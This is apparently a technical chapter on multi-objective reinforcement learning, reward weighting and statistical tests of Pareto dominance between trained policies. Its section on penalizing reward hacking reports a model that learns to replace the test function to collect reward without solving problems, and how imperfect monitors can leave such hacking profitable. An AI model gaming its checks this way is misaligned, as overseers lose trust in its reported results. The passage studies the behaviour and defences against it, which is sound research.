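Lu and Jiang illustrate interference with a model that has only two answers to a prompt. Suppose the long answer is right and the short one is wrong, so that they score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on accuracy and conciseness. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, their totals are 0.4 and 0.6. If p is the probability of the short answer, each update adds 0.2η to ln(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.2, the covariance of accuracy with the total is

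p(1 − p)(1 − 0)(0.4 − 0.6) = −0.032

With η = 1, the first update lowers accuracy by 0.034, close to the predicted 0.032. After 20 updates p is 0.93, and accuracy has fallen from 0.8 to 0.07.

None of these policies dominates another, because every update gives up accuracy for conciseness. Suppose the model can also give a third answer that is short and right, with a starting probability of 0.001 taken from the long answer's 0.8. This answer has a total of 1 and dominates the other two. The idealized update lowers accuracy to 0.45 after 10 steps and raises it to 0.94 after 20, so a fall in accuracy does not show where training will end. A real program has to sample the third answer before it can learn from it, and at first fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers contain it. If the model settles on the short wrong answer before sampling the third, it may stay with a dominated policy.

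### Nine weighting methods

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of weighting rewards. Five weight the scores: equal fixed weights, Lagrangian multipliers, Tchebycheff scalarization, PAMA and a dynamic scheme. The other four, which include multiple-gradient descent, weight the gradients. The main tests used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and three rewards that were each 0 or 1. A response earns the accuracy reward if its final answer is right, the clarity reward if it shows its steps and gives a final answer, and the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average of all the model's training responses so far.

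On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, accuracy fell at least 0.10 below its peak with eight of the nine methods, while answers became shorter and clearer. The other method, PAMA, never learned the task. On Qwen3-1.7B, seven methods improved all three scores under the same training procedure. Only equal fixed weights caused interference, and PAMA again failed to learn. Larger models behaved similarly. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

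Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone. The averages over three seeds were as follows.

| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Clarity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

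With all three rewards, accuracy fell by 0.141 from its peak. When accuracy was the only reward, it fell by 0.059, so most of the loss came from the other two rewards.

The model trained on all three rewards is less accurate than the one trained on accuracy alone, but its answers are clearer and less than a quarter as long, so neither dominates the other. The loss of accuracy is therefore not evidence of a dominated policy. The success of Qwen3-1.7B does not show that a better policy was available to Qwen2.5-1.5B, because they are different networks.

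The table contains one dominated result. The model trained on clarity alone is worse on all three measures, including clarity, than the model trained on all three rewards. The difference in clarity is 0.044, with standard deviations of 0.026 and 0.007 across seeds, so it may be partly noise.

A clearer case comes from IFEval, a test of instruction following. The rewards were helpfulness (measured by word count up to 150 words), constraint following and conciseness. PAMA, whose convergence proof guarantees only Pareto-stationary points, scored 0.969, 0.258 and 0.068, respectively. Multiple-gradient descent scored higher on all three, with 1.000, 0.541 and 0.959.

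Conciseness scores are hard to compare across runs because each run has its own moving average. The same answer can pass in one run and fail in another, and a model that shortens its answers early and then holds their length steady can keep scoring well. Length in tokens is a safer measure. For PAMA, both measures lead to the same conclusion because its answers reached the maximum length.

The covariance law fits the loss on IFEval better than the loss on MATH-500. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of prompts and declined slightly, as the law suggests. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance on almost no prompts, yet it fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute this mismatch to the law covering only a single update. Their explanation seems incomplete, since the whole fall is a sum of single updates. Either positive covariances early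 in training hid negative ones later, or the real updates differed from the idealized ones, which change each answer's probability separately.

### The COVER correction

COVER, Lu and Jiang's method, starts with equal weights and tracks a running average of each score's covariance with the quantity that drives the update. If a score's average is below a target, COVER raises the logarithm of that score's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, but raising one weight reduces the other scores' share of the total.

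With a covariance target of 0.40 for accuracy, COVER raised final accuracy on MATH-500 from 0.358 to 0.435 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The covariance never reached this target, so accuracy's share of the total weight kept rising, from 33% to 74%. But conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and the average answer grew from 116 to 189 tokens. Lu and Jiang accept that this is not a Pareto improvement. In separate runs, COVER's final accuracy was 0.353, compared with 0.359 for equal fixed weights.

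The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the loss of accuracy, while a target of 0.40 gave lower accuracy than fixed weights at the step Lu and Jiang compared. COVER also failed to stop a collapse in a summarization task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Most of the coverage was gone before COVER's weight on it had grown much.

To test whether the timing of the weight changes matters, Lu and Jiang fixed the weights at their averages over a COVER run and compared the results on IFEval. COVER scored higher on constraint following (0.714 against 0.676) and conciseness (0.890 against 0.863), but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764). The timing changed the result, but neither policy dominates the other.

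### Stalling near suboptimal policies

The covariance law does not explain why Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 behave so differently under the same training, so Lu and Jiang add an account of where training can stall. Let V be the expected total for a prompt and V* its highest possible value. They derive conditions under which some constant μ > 0 satisfies

½|∇V|² ≥ μ(V* − V)

Where this holds, the gradient can be zero only when V = V*, so there are no dominated local optima at positive weights. But if μ is small, the gradient can be tiny while V is still far below V*.

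Lu and Jiang's formula for μ contains the factor p*/(1 − p*), where p* is the probability the model currently assigns to the best answer. The factor is 1 at p* = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p* = 0.001. μ also shrinks if the best answer has a low total or if the gradient contributions of different tokens cancel. If μ is zero or negative, it provides no guarantee, and Lu and Jiang say training can then stall near suboptimal policies that favour the easy scores.

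Stalling of this kind would leave the total below its maximum, so it could produce a dominated model. A falling accuracy score does not necessarily mean that the model is dominated. It is unknown whether training stalled this way on Qwen2.5. Some terms in the formula require too much computation for a modern model, and Lu and Jiang regard the theorem mainly as a framework for explanation.

### Safety weights in fine-tuning

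Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data face a similar choice of weight. Many defences add safety examples to the customer's data and minimize a weighted sum of two losses, which measure how badly the model predicts each set of texts:

α · safety loss + (1 − α) · task loss

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, varied α for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on four kinds of task. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of malicious instructions that the model fails to refuse. The range of α that improved the task without much loss of safety was fairly wide for code and narrow for mathematics, and for some pairs of tasks the ranges barely overlapped. (In their formula α multiplies the safety loss, but in their description of the results a larger α helps the task and harms safety, so one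 of the two must be reversed. The finding about the ranges does not depend on which.)

Keeping the weight fixed also does not keep safety constant. Under DeepAlign, the strongest of the four defences tested, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose from 1.5% to 10.8% after 5 passes through a code dataset, and to 25.0% after 20 passes. With no defence, it reached 45.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that task accuracy usually kept rising too, so neither the earlier nor the later models dominate the others.

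Zhang and colleagues' own method, SPF, estimates the direction in parameter space that matters most for safety, and they find that one example can be enough to do this. SPF then removes the part of each task update that points against that direction. They report that it keeps task performance and recovers nearly all of the original safety. If so, a model with the same task performance as one trained with SPF but a higher attack success rate is dominated, and learning the task did not require its loss of safety.

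### Changing the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, shift weight between objectives during training. One reason they give is the older view that fixed weights miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, which is wrong for stochastic policies that can choose any action probabilities in each state. They also argue that an objective the model has already mastered should not keep its full weight.

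Their gradient-based method computes a separate gradient for each score. It then multiplies each weight by an exponential of the inner product between that score's gradient and the sum of all the gradients, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A score gains weight if the model is still improving on it quickly or if improving on it also helps the others. When they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

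The table gives results for GRPO. Each row averages the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that no other checkpoint from the same setup dominated. The last row comes from another experiment in the same paper, with a constant learning rate.

| Weights | Learning rate | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, most on accuracy | Declining | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
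| Fixed, equal | Declining | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, least on accuracy | Declining | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | Declining | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, least on accuracy | Constant | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

By these averages, the gradient-based weights dominate all three sets of fixed weights that had the same learning-rate schedule. The fixed weights in the last row do almost as well as the gradient-based weights, and neither dominates the other. Changing the training settings helped the fixed weights nearly as much as adapting the weights did, which suggests that the other fixed weights were dominated more because of their training settings than because they were fixed.

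A simpler method in the same paper keeps the weights fixed and multiplies the total reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the front. Because the number is the same for every answer in a batch, it should cancel when standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The small differences that Lu and colleagues found with GRPO may therefore be noise.

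The gains were limited on Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate. Lu and Jiang later included the gradient-based method as one of their nine. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its final accuracy was 0.361, compared with 0.359 for equal fixed weights.

### Spacing weights along the front

A designer who wants a range of models to choose from usually trains at evenly spaced weights, which rarely gives evenly spaced results. Suppose a model has two answers that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), with weights w and 1 − w, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Language-model training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best probability of the first answer is

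1 / (1 + e^(−(2w − 1)/β))

With β = 0.1, eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 give eleven models, eight of which have a probability within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 require weights of about 0.43, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.57.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, choose such weights automatically. As w increases, the best policy's scores move along the front at a speed v(w), and the distance covered by weight w is

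s(w) = ∫₀^w v(u) du

To place N + 1 evenly spaced points, SURF picks the weights at which s(w)/s(1) equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. The speed is usually unknown, so SURF trains at some initial weights, estimates s(w) from the distances between neighbouring results, chooses new weights and repeats.

The theory requires a unique best policy at every weight and a speed that is never zero. The KL penalty helps meet these conditions in finite environments. Without it, the result can jump from one corner of the front to the next, however closely the weights are spaced. Jiang and colleagues also assume that training comes close to the best policy at each weight. If a run ended at a dominated policy, its scores would lie off the front and distort the estimated distances.

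### Ranking answers by dominance

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, rank outputs by Pareto dominance instead of adding their scores on several pass-or-fail checks. Suppose three programs score (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) on three tests. The first dominates the third, and the second is incomparable with both. A reward for passing every test gives all three 0. A reward for the share of tests passed puts the first above the third, but also above the second, which dominance does not justify.

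Their method, POLPO, gives each answer a score s_i, equal to a constant times the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability under a reference model. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for every possible ranking of the answers. POLPO then raises the combined probability of all rankings that respect the dominance relations. In the example, this is the probability that the first program ranks above the third:

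e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₃))

The second program drops out, so the update neither rewards nor punishes it.

In a small programming task with 60 checks, POLPO reached a 90% chance of passing every check after about 100,000 sampled programs, with all five seeds. When only passing every check earned a reward, no run reached 90% within 512,000 programs. When the reward was based on the share of checks passed, one to three of the five runs did, depending on the version of the task. In one version, the model's programs with this reward passed 98% of checks on average but almost never passed the check for the number 33.

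The gains on language models were smaller. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Qwen3-0.6B solved 44.7% of problems with POLPO and 42.5% with the pass-share reward. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 67.9% and 66.6%, a difference not much larger than the spread across seeds. Another test combined mathematics with formatting instructions. When Qwen3-0.6B could reason before answering, the model trained with POLPO gave the right answer in 40.2% of cases and met every instruction in 78.1%, compared with 38.8% and 70.5% for the model trained with the pass-share reward. The POLPO model therefore dominates the pass-share model on these averages. When it could not reason first, the POLPO model followed instructions better than a model rewarded only for passing everything but was less accurate, so neither dominated.

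Yamashita and colleagues note that their method learns nothing from a group of answers in which none dominates another. This would partly help in the workshop example. Stay and Fast are incomparable, so the robot would not learn from early collisions to stay outside, and any group that included both Careful and Stay would favour Careful. But Careful does not dominate Fast either, so a robot that always chose Fast would keep doing so, however much its designer disliked collisions. POLPO is better suited to tasks in which a single answer can pass every check than to tasks with a real trade-off.

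### Penalizing reward hacking

Some penalties target a particular behaviour instead of a general score. One benchmark trains Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate flaw that lets the model replace the function used to test its code. The model can then collect the reward without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. It almost never did this before training, but began after 80 to 100 updates and ended up doing it in about 79% of its answers.

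The researchers tried two remedies that rely on a monitor to flag suspected hacks. A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged answer, and screening removes the answer from the update. A remedy counted as successful if the trained model hacked no more, and solved no fewer problems, than a baseline trained without the flaw. This criterion resembles a test for Pareto dominance on hacking and problems solved, except that a model that only equals the baseline on both also passes.

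With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either remedy also solved more problems than the baseline, which surprised the researchers. On these averages, the model trained with the penalty dominates the baseline, but the model trained with screening does not, because it still hacks a little.

The size of the penalty mattered when the monitor was imperfect. A correct answer earned 3.5, a wrong but properly formatted one earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3, so a hack that was caught earned 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks, a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure. One run with such a monitor did learn to hack. Penalizing detected hacks can also leave undetected ones in place. A penalty of 4 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also punish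 innocent answers more when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

False alarms can also produce a dominated model. One monitor, a language model acting as a judge, caught most hacks but was right only about half the time during training. Another monitor, a probe, was about 80% accurate. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. Training with the probe's penalty eliminated hacking and produced models that solved significantly more problems than those trained with the judge's. The judge's models were therefore dominated, apparently because the judge penalized so many honest answers.

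Across monitors, the share of problems solved was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with the penalty at equal monitor accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3, p = 0.03). But hacking rose above 20% in four runs with screening and only one with a penalty.

The researchers compared each remedy with the baseline by averaging 30 scores per test problem (ten answers from each of three seeds) and applying a paired t-test across problems. A remedy passed if it was not significantly worse, but this does not show that it was no worse, because a small or noisy test can miss a real loss. Averaging over seeds also hides the large differences between training runs. Most runs either showed no hacking or reached rates of 40% to 60%, so an average of 15% did not match the rate in any of the three runs it came from.

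## Testing whether one trained policy dominates another

In the reward-hacking benchmark, a remedy passed unless it was significantly worse than the baseline, so small, noisy experiments made passing easier. A test of dominance should instead put the burden of proof on the claim that one policy dominates another.

A tester can only estimate J_R and J_C by averaging over a finite number of episodes, and so has to decide whether the gaps between two policies are larger than chance would produce. As before, g is A's task return minus B's, and h is B's safety cost minus A's, so a positive value of either favours A.

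### Episodes and seeds

A company about to deploy one of two saved networks can settle whether that network dominates the other by running both for more episodes. A researcher recommending a training method needs to know what the method will produce next time, so they have to train again with new seeds, the random numbers that fix each training run.

In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) measured both kinds of variation in simulated robots. They ran each saved policy for 256 episodes and repeated each training procedure with 10 seeds.

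Confusing the two kinds of variation leads to large errors. Suppose the policies that a method produces differ in true task return with a standard deviation of 2, and the return of any one policy varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5. After 1,000 episodes, the standard error for one saved policy is 5/√1000, or 0.16. With five seeds and 1,000 episodes each, the standard error for the *method* is

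√(2²/5 + 5²/5000) = 0.90

Running more episodes cannot bring this below 0.89. A tester who treats the 5,000 episodes as independent gets 0.08 instead, and will find differences between methods that disappear when somebody repeats the training.

Few researchers have the computing power to train with many seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that most papers use 3 to 10 runs, and that five runs on each of some fifty Atari games already take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games, then drew smaller sets of runs at random to see how much the results varied. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in the published scores was probably better. The median score across games required closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the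 20 or 30 that many researchers believe are enough.

Averages over seeds can also mislead when runs end at very different policies. Suppose half of method A's runs end at Careful, which scores (8, 0), and half at Stay, which scores (0, 0), while every run of method B produces a policy that scores (3, 0.5). A's average of (4, 0) strictly dominates B's, yet half of A's runs earn no reward. It helps to report the probability that a random run of A dominates a random run of B, which is 50% here. For single scores, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar measure, the average probability of improvement.

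### Decisions to make in advance

Before looking at any results, the tester should write down:

- how she computes the two scores, in which units, and with or without discounting
- the margins m_R and m_C, the largest shortfalls on each score that she will treat as no worse
- the start states, the number of episodes, and the rule for choosing which saved version of each policy to test
- whether the policy draws its actions at random or always takes the most probable one, and whether a safety filter is running

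Any of these choices can change the result. For example, Flageat and colleagues switched off random action choice when they evaluated policies trained with SAC. Suppose the workshop robot always enters and is careful 95% of the time, which gives it a safety cost of 0.2. If the tester makes it take its most probable action, it is always careful and its cost is 0. Both figures are correct, but only the one measured under the owner's settings describes the robot in use.

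The margins should be based on the consequences of harm, not on the noise in the experiment. If the workshop can tolerate one extra bump in every five trips, and the cost counts bumps, then m_C is 0.2. If the margin were set at one standard error instead, running fewer episodes would widen it and make the test more lenient.

### The hypothesis test

Clinical trials pose the same problem. A new drug may have to be better than the old one on some measure, such as effectiveness, and worse by no more than a set margin on the others, such as safety. Statisticians call the second requirement non-inferiority. *A Unified Approach to Simultaneous Testing of Superiority and Non-inferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods for testing both together.

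In the present notation, the claim that A dominates B up to a margin has two parts:

g ≥ −m_R and h ≥ −m_C

g > m_R or h > m_C

For the first line, the tester computes the z-scores (g + m_R)/SE_g and (h + m_C)/SE_h, where SE is the standard error of the measured gap. For the second, she computes (g − m_R)/SE_g and (h − m_C)/SE_h. With many episodes, each z-score exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time if the true gap is exactly on the boundary.

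The two tests that A is no worse, one on reward and one on cost, need no correction for multiple testing. If A's true cost is worse than the margin allows, a false claim requires the cost test to go wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. A must also pass the reward test, which can only lower that rate. The same argument applies if A's true reward is worse than the margin allows. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, use the idea to simplify the tests that show a generic drug is equivalent to the brand-name one.

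The requirement to be better on at least one score does need a correction, because A has two chances to pass. If A is exactly on the boundary for both scores and the errors are independent, A has a 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, chance of passing at least one test at the 5% level. Testing each score at 2.5%, with a threshold of 1.96, reduces that chance to below 5%. A tester who chooses in advance the score on which A must be better runs only one test and can keep the threshold of 1.645.

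A claim of dominance is false either because A is worse on some score or because it is better on none. Each of these errors now has a probability of at most 5%, so the whole procedure does too. Chen and colleagues credit this combination of tests to Tamhane and Logan (2004), but regard it as needlessly strict, because a lucky result on one score leads to a false claim only if A also passes both tests of being no worse. They therefore look for a single significance level to use in all the tests, which for two scores lies between 2.5% and 5%. When the scores are uncorrelated and the samples are large, this level is about 4.6% if the margins for "better" and "no worse" total one standard error, and 2.9% if they total three.

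In simulations, Chen and colleagues' method detected real differences more often than earlier methods. But its margin for being no worse affects whether a treatment counts as *better*, and Röhmel and colleagues had argued in 2006 that it should not. A lead of 1.8 standard errors beyond the margin for "better" counts as better if the two margins add up to one standard error, but not if they add up to three. The method is also unnecessarily strict when both margins are zero. Being no worse and being better are then the same test, so 5% is enough by the intersection-union argument, but the method still uses 2.5%. For most comparisons of policies, the simpler procedure seems good enough.

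These thresholds assume large samples. With five seeds per method, the usual t-distribution raises 1.645 to 1.86 and 1.96 to 2.31.

### A worked example

Suppose two saved policies, A and B, each run for 200 separate episodes. A averages a task return of 9.2 and a safety cost of 1.1, and B averages 8.5 and 1.5. The standard deviation across episodes is 3 for return and 2.5 for cost. The standard errors of the differences between the two policies' averages are therefore 3 × √(2/200) = 0.3 for return and 0.25 for cost.

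| Claim about A | Measured gap plus margin | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on return, no margin | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 |
| Better on cost, no margin | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| No worse on cost, margin 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.4 |

The data do not establish strict dominance at the 5% level, because 1.6 is just below 1.645. If the tester had set a cost margin of 0.2 and a reward margin of 0 in advance, A would pass as no worse on cost and better on return. A would pass even if she had not specified in advance which score it should be better on, because 2.33 is above 1.96.

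This example also shows why she has to agree on the margin beforehand. A margin of only 0.02 would raise the z-score for cost from 1.6 to 1.68. Someone who had already seen the result could choose that margin, call it negligible, and turn a failed test into a pass. Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to pass-or-fail tests, and intervals help here because readers can apply their own margin to them. The one-sided 95% lower bounds are 0.21 for A's lead on return and −0.01 for its lead on cost.

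The penalized total would have hidden the weak evidence on cost. At λ = 1, A leads by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, with a standard error of 0.39 if the two errors are independent, so z is 2.8. A policy that led by 1.5 on return but trailed by 0.4 on cost would have the same total lead.

Without a margin, some true cases of dominance are impossible to confirm. Careful dominates Stay, for example, but their costs are equal. When two policies have equal true costs, a test of whether A's cost is lower passes only 5% of the time, however many episodes the tester runs. With a margin of 0.2 and the standard deviation used above, running about 1,900 episodes per policy gives her an 80% chance of showing that A is no worse on cost. Halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes needed.

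### Failing to show dominance

If A fails the test, A and B are not necessarily incomparable. Agarwal and colleagues warn more generally that a statistically nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect. Suppose the true gaps between A and B are 0.7 and 0.4, so that A strictly dominates B. With 200 episodes each, A would pass the return test 75% of the time and the cost test 48% of the time. If the errors are independent, the experiment would detect the dominance only 36% of the time, because A must pass both tests.

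Showing that policies A and B are incomparable requires its own evidence. The tester has to show that A is better than B on one score by more than that score's margin, and worse on the other by more than that score's margin. Because both parts must hold, she can again test each at the 5% level, provided that she decided in advance which score A would be better on.

Suppose A's measured lead on cost were 0.1 instead of 0.4. With a margin of 0.2, the z-score for being no worse is (0.1 + 0.2)/0.25 = 1.2, which is too low to conclude that A is no worse. There is also no evidence that A is worse, because its measured lead is positive. The comparison is therefore unresolved, and more episodes are needed to settle it.

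### Paired episodes

An easier remedy is often to run both policies under the same conditions, such as the same start state and the same people walking about in the workshop, or the same prompts for language models. The tester then computes the difference in each episode and the standard error of those differences. If the two policies' scores have a correlation of ρ across episodes, the standard error is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent runs.

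A correlation of 0.6 lowers the standard error for cost in the worked example from 0.25 to 0.16 and raises the z-score from 1.6 to 2.5. A would then pass as strictly better on cost with no margin, and a correlation of only 0.1 would have been just enough for A to pass.

Pairing episodes helps more when they stay similar. Two robots that start in the same place soon go different ways, and after that few of the same random events affect both. Pairing training runs by seed usually helps less, because two methods that start from the same seed collect different experience almost at once. Agarwal and colleagues add that fixing the seed may not even make a run repeatable, because some GPU computations vary from one run to the next.

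### Bootstrap regions

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The tester draws 200 episodes at random from A's 200, allowing repeats, does the same for B, and computes the gaps g and h. If the episodes are paired, she draws whole pairs instead. Either way, she keeps each episode's reward and cost together. Repeating this ten thousand times gives ten thousand points (g, h).

If the errors are independent, about 94% of the cloud in the worked example would lie where both gaps are positive. That share would change if long, productive episodes also tended to cause more harm. Unlike two separate intervals, a plot of the cloud can show such a correlation.

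Requiring an ellipse that contains 95% of the cloud to lie entirely inside the margins is stricter than necessary, because the ellipse accounts for errors in every direction at once, while the test needs only a lower bound on each score. A passed the test, although the ellipse reaches down to −0.03 on return and to −0.21 on cost, which is slightly beyond the margin of 0.2. Assuming that a 5% equivalence test always corresponds to a 90% confidence set is another mistake in matching tests to regions, which Berger and Hsu warn against.

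To compare training methods, the tester should resample whole runs instead of episodes. Agarwal and colleagues recommend resampling runs separately within each task, and they found that the resulting confidence intervals were too narrow with only three runs. Three runs allow ten different resamples, and on average one resample in nine repeats a single run three times.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend summarizing runs by the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less noisy than the median but a poor summary of a safety cost. If a policy has a cost of 390 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the others, the interquartile mean of its cost is 0.

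### Rare violations

Bootstrap methods and z-scores fail if no violation occurs during the evaluation. Every resample then contains no violations, so the standard error is 0 and the policy looks perfectly safe.

If each episode has a probability p of containing a violation, the probability of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level:

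p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A hundred episodes without a violation are therefore consistent with a violation rate of up to 3%, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3%. The upper bound is about 4.7/n if there was one violation in the n episodes, and about 6.3/n if there were two.

This bound also applies when comparing two policies. A's violation rate cannot exceed B's by more than A's own rate, so n episodes of A without a violation are enough to bound the excess by a margin m when n is at least 3/m. For a margin of 0.001, that means 3,000 episodes, whatever B's violation rate is.

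The severity of a violation matters just as much. If the worst violation does 4 units of harm, as a fast trip through the workshop does, 1,000 clean episodes show that J_C is at most about 0.012. If a violation can do 400 units of harm, the same episodes show only that J_C is at most about 1.2. If the worst possible harm is unknown, clean episodes put no upper limit on J_C.

When both policies have a few violations, the tester can compare the counts. Suppose A has 3 violations and B has 12, in 1,000 episodes each. If the true rates were equal, each of the 15 violations would be equally likely to come from either policy, and the chance of A having 3 or fewer would be 1.8%. The counts are therefore good evidence that A's rate is lower.

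### Testing whole distributions

An average can hide bad episodes. Flageat and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that have the same expected return. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, while the other always cooks a slightly plainer breakfast. To tell such policies apart, they subtract a multiple of the spread in returns from the expected return. They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between an episode's return and the median return.

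The median absolute deviation does not work on Flageat and colleagues' own example. More than half of the first robot's breakfasts are superb, so the measure is 0 if these all have the same return. The researchers chose it to be insensitive to outliers, so the burnt eggs have no effect on it. The interquartile range, which they offer as an alternative, is also 0. The burnt eggs do increase the standard deviation.

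First-order stochastic dominance compares whole distributions, and a plot is enough to check it in the sample. Agarwal and colleagues recommend performance profiles, which show the share of runs that score above each possible value. If A's curve is never below B's for return and never above B's for cost, then A first-order stochastically dominates B on each score in the sample.

Showing that this also holds for the true distributions takes far more data. With 95% confidence, 1,000 episodes only guarantee that a curve of this kind is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one at every value. That margin is too wide to detect a catastrophe that happens in one episode out of a hundred. A tester who worries about catastrophes does better to fix one threshold in advance, count the episodes that exceed it, and use the bounds for rare violations.

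### Picking the best of many runs

Most comparisons involve policies that somebody has already selected. Suppose a sweep produces 20 policies, each with a true task return of 8, and the standard error of each measurement is 0.5. On average, the highest measured return is about 8.9. If the tester compares each policy with a baseline whose return is known to be 8, the chance that at least one appears significantly better at the 5% level is 64%.

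Selecting on safety causes the same problem. Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true cost of 1.2, and the limit is 1. If each estimated cost has a standard error of 0.2, there is a 97% chance that at least one checkpoint appears to meet the limit. A designer who deploys the highest-return checkpoint among those that appear to meet the limit will therefore nearly always deploy one that breaks it.

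Choosing the policy with one set of episodes and measuring it again with another avoids selection bias. The new measurements are independent of the luck that affected the choice, so on average they equal the policy's true scores.

Agarwal and colleagues found that selecting for high scores had reversed a published comparison. The paper on CURL, an algorithm for learning Atari games from little data, used an evaluation that favours high scores, similar to reporting the maximum score during training. The published scores for DER, an older algorithm, measured only final performance and looked worse. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published results.

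Reporting the last policy of every run avoids this bias but can miss better policies from earlier in the run. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) studied simulated control tasks in which performance rose and fell during training. Both the last policy and the best of those evaluated at regular intervals could be considerably worse than the best policy the run had produced. A final policy may therefore be dominated because the wrong checkpoint was kept. Echevarrieta and colleagues recommend choosing the policy on separate validation episodes, within a fixed computing budget. They also point out that scores taken from the training data, which need no extra computation, tend to be too high.

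Fresh episodes correct the score of a saved policy, but not a claim about the training method. The best policy from 20 seeds may really be better than the other 19, and new episodes will confirm this without showing what the next seed will produce. To find that out, the researcher has to train again with the chosen settings and new seeds.

Unequal tuning has a similar effect. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings and that common practice yields weak evidence. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across settings. If a researcher tries 50 settings of her own method and 5 of the other, her method's best score will be about 1.1 higher on average than the other's.

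Even if a designer only wants to know whether some policy in a sweep dominates her current one, her test has to account for selection among the candidates. With 19 candidates, she could test each at a significance level of 5%/19, or about 0.26%. Or she could use half of her episodes to pick the most promising candidate and the other half to test only that candidate at 5%.

### Finding the undominated policies

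When there are many candidates, running each for the same number of episodes is wasteful. Deciding how to divide the episodes is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Here each saved policy is an option, and running it for one episode gives a noisy pair of scores. Researchers call the task of finding all the undominated options *Pareto-set identification*.

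A simple approach is to drop dominated policies during testing. Suppose a tester has 20 policies and can run 20,000 episodes in total. She runs each policy 100 times and finds that others clearly dominate 15 of them. If she splits the remaining 18,000 episodes among the other five, each gets 3,700 in total instead of the 1,000 it would get from an equal split among all 20, and its standard errors are about half as large. She has to use stricter thresholds than usual when dropping policies, because 20 policies form 380 ordered pairs and she looks at the data more than once.

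The number of episodes needed to drop a policy depends on the smaller of the two leads that another policy has over it. For the coin-flipping robot, the smaller lead is Careful's lead of 1 on cost. If the noise is the same for both scores, detecting a lead of 0.1 would take a hundred times as many episodes. The smaller lead is closely related to the Pareto suboptimality gap. According to Qiu and colleagues, several papers on bandits with multiple rewards have used this gap as their target since Drugan and Nowé (2013).

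Since Stay has a gap of 0, a rule that requires a clear lead on both scores will never drop it. Qiu and colleagues add that an algorithm that minimizes the gap may return any of the undominated policies, and the user cannot steer it towards the trade-off she wants.

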